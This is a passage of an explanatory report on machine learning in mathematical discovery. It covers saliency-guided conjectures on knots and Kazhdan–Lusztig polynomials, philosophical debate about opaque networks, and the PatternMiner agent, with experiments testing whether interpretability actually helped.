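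However, the simplest statistics might have missed two of the three inputs. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite slope. If the data contained both versions of every knot, the average signature would be zero at every value of λ, so λ and the signature would be uncorrelated. The same applies to b. Only a would correlate with the signature, although the slope depends on all three inputs. Davis's objection therefore holds for methods that consider the inputs together, but not for screening them one at a time.

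He also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition" in the title of the *Nature* paper. In his view, the mathematicians learned from the network which features seemed important, and any intuitive understanding came from their own work.

### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

Davies and colleagues applied the same approach to a harder problem about permutations. Swapping two entries of a permutation can put more pairs out of order, as when 123 becomes 321. The Bruhat graph has an arrow for every such swap. If arrows lead from permutation u to permutation w, all the permutations on paths between them form a Bruhat interval.

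The pair u and w also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, defined by a complicated recurrence. For 1234 and 3412, it is 1 + q. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that the shape of the interval determines the polynomial even with the names of the permutations erased.

Some intervals contained 362,880 permutations, yet their polynomials had degree at most four. The researchers trained a network on 24,000 unlabelled intervals, and it predicted the four coefficients with accuracies from 63% to 98%. When they gave it only part of each interval, chosen with the help of earlier mathematics, the accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99%.

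An analysis of this network highlighted the arrows for extremal reflections, which are swaps that involve the first or last element. The mathematicians had not expected this, and they used it to develop a way of dividing an interval, called a hypercube decomposition, and a simple formula for calculating the polynomial from it. They proved that, for each interval, the formula gives the correct polynomial for at least one decomposition along extremal reflections, but they did not show how to recognise that decomposition without the labels. They then conjectured that the formula is correct for every hypercube decomposition. Computer checks confirmed this for all intervals of permutations of up to seven elements, and for more than a million intervals with eight or nine. If the conjecture is true, combinatorial invariance follows for permutations.

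Davis gives the network much more credit here. The inputs are too numerous and the relation too complex for his argument about ordinary statistics to apply, and the mathematicians learned something new from the analysis. But he notes that they needed deep knowledge of the problem at almost every step, including the design of the network. He would also like to know how many ways of presenting the intervals they tried before one worked, because without that number it is hard to judge how much searching the network saved.

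### The 2026 proof and the highlighted arrows

Progress on the conjecture was gradual at first. According to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, Gaetz, Barkley and Lam proved in 2026 that the polynomial's coefficient of q depends only on simple combinatorial data. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*, published in May 2026, still described the full conjecture as one of the most intriguing open problems in its area.

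An internal OpenAI model then proved it in full generality. The manuscript is dated 24 September 2026, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as number 168. Three later works mention the proof but don't explain how it works: *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026), *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (Libedinsky, 2026) and *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). This report therefore leaves open whether the proof uses the highlighted arrows.

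Whether a proof uses extremal reflections would not settle whether the attribution was faithful. The same fact can have several proofs, so the network could have relied on extremal reflections even if the proof did not, or the reverse.

The conjecture about hypercube decompositions also remains useful. It is stronger than combinatorial invariance, so a proof of invariance doesn't automatically prove it. It would also provide a formula, whereas invariance only guarantees that two intervals of the same shape have the same polynomial. According to Libedinsky, the problem of defining the polynomials directly from the interval's structure is wide open. Another stronger version of invariance, which breaks the paths through an interval into smaller classes, is also unsettled, although Esposito and colleagues have proved a first substantial case.

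### When opacity does no harm

Duede argues that whether anyone can justify a claim that rests on an opaque network depends on the network's role, in response to philosophers who often worry that nobody can. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists look for ideas, and the context of justification, in which they defend them. Opacity is a problem if the network's output is itself the finding, but it doesn't weaken the justification if the output only suggests what to investigate and something else justifies the result. His main example is the knot theorem, because no step of its proof depends on the network.

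He considers the objection that saliency was itself an attempt to see inside the network. He answers that it concerned only the inputs, which were never opaque, and that it merely saved time, since the researchers could have tried combinations of inputs until they found the most predictive ones. This is convincing for the 220 combinations of three invariants but less so for the Bruhat intervals, where there are far too many sets of arrows to try. Even there, the mathematicians' formula rests on a proof, so his central argument still holds.

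Duede's other example has no proof. A network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Scientists then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede says the revised theory is justified by its fit with physical principles and its better predictions, not by the network. Such support is a weaker safeguard than a proof. If the network had learned a shortcut in the earthquake records, the three quantities might reproduce it, and tests on similar records might not reveal the mistake.

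Opacity is a problem during discovery, even in mathematics. Unfaithful scores can lead mathematicians to study the wrong features for months, and researchers are less likely to publish such failures than a theorem.

### PatternMiner

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues automated much of this work. In their PatternMiner system, a language-model agent receives a broad mathematical question, generates examples with mathematical software and trains small models on them. It interprets these models, states a conjecture and searches for counterexamples, which it uses to revise the conjecture or train another model. It can attempt a proof at any time, and every proof goes through adversarial review.

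They applied it to five problems from a survey by Richard Stanley. One concerns Kronecker coefficients, which are nonnegative integers. Each coefficient is determined by three partitions of the same number n, where a partition is a way to write n as a sum, such as 10 = 5 + 3 + 2. The agent trained gradient-boosted trees to predict which coefficients are zero, and feature importance was concentrated on the largest part of each partition.

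This led the agent to a known condition, Murnaghan's inequalities, which compare the three remainders left after subtracting each partition's largest part from n. If the coefficient is positive, no remainder can be greater than the sum of the other two. For partitions of 10 with largest parts 9, 9 and 5, the remainders are 1, 1 and 5, so the coefficient must be zero. The agent tried to extend the condition to the two largest parts, but a counterexample refuted the extension.

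The feature importance scores highlighted the right numbers but not the inequality between them. A language model may also have seen Murnaghan's inequalities in its training data, so it could recognise them from a small hint. The rediscovery shows that the scores were a useful guide, but not that an agent without this knowledge would have found the condition.

PatternMiner also proved new theorems on four of the problems. Their origins are instructive, because few of them came directly from an interpreted model.

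| Subject | New result | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Products of Schubert polynomials | No test of a certain kind that keeps a fixed number of dimensions can detect every zero coefficient. | A search for zeros that known tests miss, and a suggestion from the researchers |
| A refined version of the same coefficients | An inequality that settles two published conjectures | Computed examples |
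| Row sums of character tables, which summarise the structure of a group | A formula and a faster algorithm for some rows | Known character formulas |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Strict limits on any counterexample to combinatorial invariance at length 13 | Computation and algebra |
| Immanants, which generalise determinants | Certain coefficients are never negative in a larger family of cases. | An extension of a known calculation |

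OpenAI's proof has since made the result on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials unnecessary. In that investigation, simple thresholds for predicting individual terms had come from the small models, and the best two failed on an example that the agent had held back. Zeng and colleagues report that the system's common failures include interpretations that add nothing new. Some patterns only confirmed known facts, and others never led to a concise conjecture.

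### Did looking inside the model help?

Zeng and colleagues tested this with a transformer trained on Schubert polynomials. Given three permutations, it chose which neighbouring values to swap in the second so that a certain coefficient would be positive. Two agents received the transformer's predictions on the same 320 pairs of examples and had 60 minutes to write a mathematical rule for the task. One also saw the results of interventions that replaced the output of one attention head with its output on the other example in the pair.

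| Result on 249 new pairs | Predictions only | Predictions and interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid swap for both examples | 174 (70%) | 214 (86%) |
| Success with related pairs grouped and each group weighted equally | 70.8% | 80.3% |
| Pairs that only this agent's rule solved | 6 | 46 |

The difference of 16 percentage points is large, but each condition had only one session, and two agents with identical information might also write rules of different quality. Weighting the groups equally reduces the gap to less than 10 points. It is also unclear how the interventions led to the better rule, because they showed which attention heads mattered, while the rule's extra ingredients were mathematical tests that don't obviously follow from that information. Repeating the experiment many times, with a third agent that received shuffled intervention results, would show whether the content of the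 evidence helped.

The transformer shows that a component can influence a model's choices without being necessary in most cases. Replacing the outputs of four selected heads changed the relevant score by 15.7 on average, compared with 4.1 for similar sets of random heads. When the researchers set those four heads to zero, the transformer still solved 215 of the 249 pairs.

Another control gave a clearly negative result. Zeng and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature has a meaning. The best of its 1,024 features separated zero coefficients from positive ones with an AUC of 0.9854. The best of 1,024 random combinations of the same internal values had an AUC of 0.9855. The information was present in the internal values, but the learned features revealed it no better than random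 ones, so the high AUC does not by itself show that the autoencoder discovered a mathematical concept inside the model.
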